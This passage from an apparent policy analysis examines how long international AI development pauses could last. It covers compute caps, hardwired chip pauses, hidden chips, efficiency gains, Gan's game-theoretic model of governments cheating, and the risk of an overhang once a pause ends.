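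The co-authors judge a pause by whether it stops anyone from training a model well beyond the present frontier. They say such a run would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be very hard to disguise as ordinary inference. They accept that training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect.

Cheating at the frontier would be very hard at first, but it would get easier as methods improved. Suppose someone hid a thousand H100s, about one in every 40,000 of the world's H100-equivalents. In a year they could perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed. Turning the formula round gives the fastest yearly gain at which the pause would still last ten years:

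greatest yearly gain = (AGI compute ÷ hidden compute)^(1 ÷ 10)

For a compute cap to hold off AGI for ten years, training efficiency could improve by no more than about 1.5-fold a year if AGI needs 10^27 FLOP, or about 2.4-fold a year if it needs 10^29. Researchers have measured faster improvement than either, so a ten-year delay is plausible only if the pause itself slows research.

A hardwired pause would probably delay AGI for longer than an ordinary cap on the size of training runs. Researchers would have fewer training chips each year, so they would run fewer and smaller experiments, and companies couldn't use the new chips to train existing models further with reinforcement learning. An ordinary cap does neither. A ten-year delay seems more believable under a hardwired pause than under a 10^27 cap on training compute, though it still assumes that no small group finds a new approach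 that gets there sooner.

It also depends on what happens before the new chips are ready. The co-authors warn that countries might not keep to the pause without a thorough count of existing training chips. Inspectors would also have to watch chip factories closely. The companies whose models went into the new chips could become monopolies. Fithian says the tools for checking what chips are doing still need work. The plan also requires that China and the United States both want a pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing.

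### Restricting research for decades

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, but a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP probably couldn't hold off AGI for that long. They would therefore let officials lower the cap as methods improve, and restrict research into better methods.

Lowering the cap works only while inspectors can find the computers capable of training AGI. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If AGI needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and better methods cut that requirement threefold each year, such a cluster could train it in a year-long run after 7.8 years of progress. If the requirement fell twentyfold each year, this would be possible after 2.8 years. A single gaming card could do the same after 12.6 years at the slower rate or 4.6 years at the faster one.

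The agreement would last 30 years against the 16-chip cluster only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.33-fold a year if AGI needs 10^27 FLOP, or 1.55-fold if it needs 10^29 FLOP. The lower figure is close to Steve Byrnes's estimate of how quickly the core learning algorithm has improved since 2018. So the agreement might last three decades if governments stopped nearly all the gains from better data and post-training and left other efficiency gains alone, or if they slowed overall efficiency growth to a similar rate.

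In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. This is much shorter than the six years in the table because he is talking about progress of any kind, not just the arrival of AGI. Under a cap without research restrictions, developers would soon train better models than they could when the cap took effect, even if AGI was still years away.

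Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard each would be to reverse. Collecting widely scattered chips would be difficult. Undoing algorithmic progress or getting rid of a dangerous model after training would be almost impossible. Training leaves copies of the parameters on many chips, and nobody can prove to a rival government that they have deleted them all. He finds no clear point at which governments would know they had waited too long, so he recommends acting early, starting with tracking chips and limiting direct sales to small buyers.

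Joe Carlsmith, who made the estimates of the brain's computing speed, reaches a similar conclusion about what limits a long pause in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views. He argues that governments would find it much harder to monitor algorithmic research than to control access to compute. As methods improve, any compute that escapes the rules can produce a more capable model. He thinks this could greatly shorten how long an agreement lasts, particularly between countries that expect each other to race ahead wherever inspectors can't look.

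Inspectors can slow research that runs on chips they know about. They can review training code for new methods, check training data for forbidden improvements and use AI classifiers to look for restricted research in what models read and write. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that none of this can rule out research in a secret data centre. Checking what models read and write during inference is especially demanding because a useful model can run on relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover almost every suitable cluster.

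Decades are therefore possible under MIRI's terms but far from assured. They require an early start, very slow efficiency gains and few hidden chips.

### How long would governments keep to an agreement?

A government could also break the pause before anyone trained AGI within its terms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this as a game between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop increasing AI capabilities but continue safety research. Each can secretly resume capabilities work, and each pays for monitoring to deter the other.

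The agreement works only while a country has enough time to respond after discovering a secret advance. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a cheater who starts later has more chips and can pass the level at which the leader stopped in less time. A follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in.

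A shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring. In month 18.9, the warning window falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed for deterrence starts to cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. At the original cost, a verified commitment by both countries to do extra safety research would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

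None of these dates is late enough for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. But Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. They depend on assumed values for what each government would gain and lose, and on an initial catch-up time of 12 months, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. The direction of the result is more useful than the dates because it would hold for any pause in which the stock of training chips keeps growing.

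Gan's model also suggests a reason to stop making training chips. The window shrinks in the model because compute grows, so a freeze on training hardware would remove the main cause. Better algorithms could still shorten the window, but more slowly if researchers had fewer chips to test them on. A pause that included a hardware freeze might therefore last longer, both politically and technically, if governments could agree to it.

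### Would progress jump when the cap ended?

Critics of a pause often warn that it would create an overhang, a stock of chips and ideas that developers couldn't fully use until the pause ended. Developers might then use them all at once and improve AI much faster than they would have without a pause. If world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a five-year pause, it would be about 119 times larger at the end. The first large training run afterward could then be a hundred times bigger than any before it, and could also use five years of improvements in algorithms.

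AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump like this requires the cap to end suddenly and developers to be able to catch up with where they would have been without the cap. The cap could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Regulators could also end it gradually by raising the limit in steps.

Developers probably couldn't catch up completely after a pause. They learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had already done one of 10^27. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and a pause would interrupt all of that. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would be somewhere between full catch-up and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't claim to know where.

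Other technologies offer little evidence for a jump. In a separate post, AI Impacts concluded that none of them had shown an overhang. A commenter on the post suggested that AI may be different, because most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, while AI may be held back by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

A partial jump wouldn't necessarily make a pause harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that makes up some of the lost time after a pause because its compute has grown in the meantime. In this model, an early pause can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer then spends less time exposed to the dangers of the later stages. But the AI system already in use poses a risk during the pause, and if the pause begins after about month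 12.8 of the modelled period, that added risk is greater than the reduction in later risk. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that the risk from training stronger systems rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly could make things worse.

The size of the jump after a cap ended would depend largely on which chips companies had kept buying. If the law capped only the size of training runs, they could fill data centres with hardware able to train a far larger model as soon as the cap was lifted. Under a hardwired pause, most of the new chips would be useless for training, and developers would have to wait for factories to make others. They would still have any algorithms they had found in the meantime, including ones that had seemed of little use in small runs.
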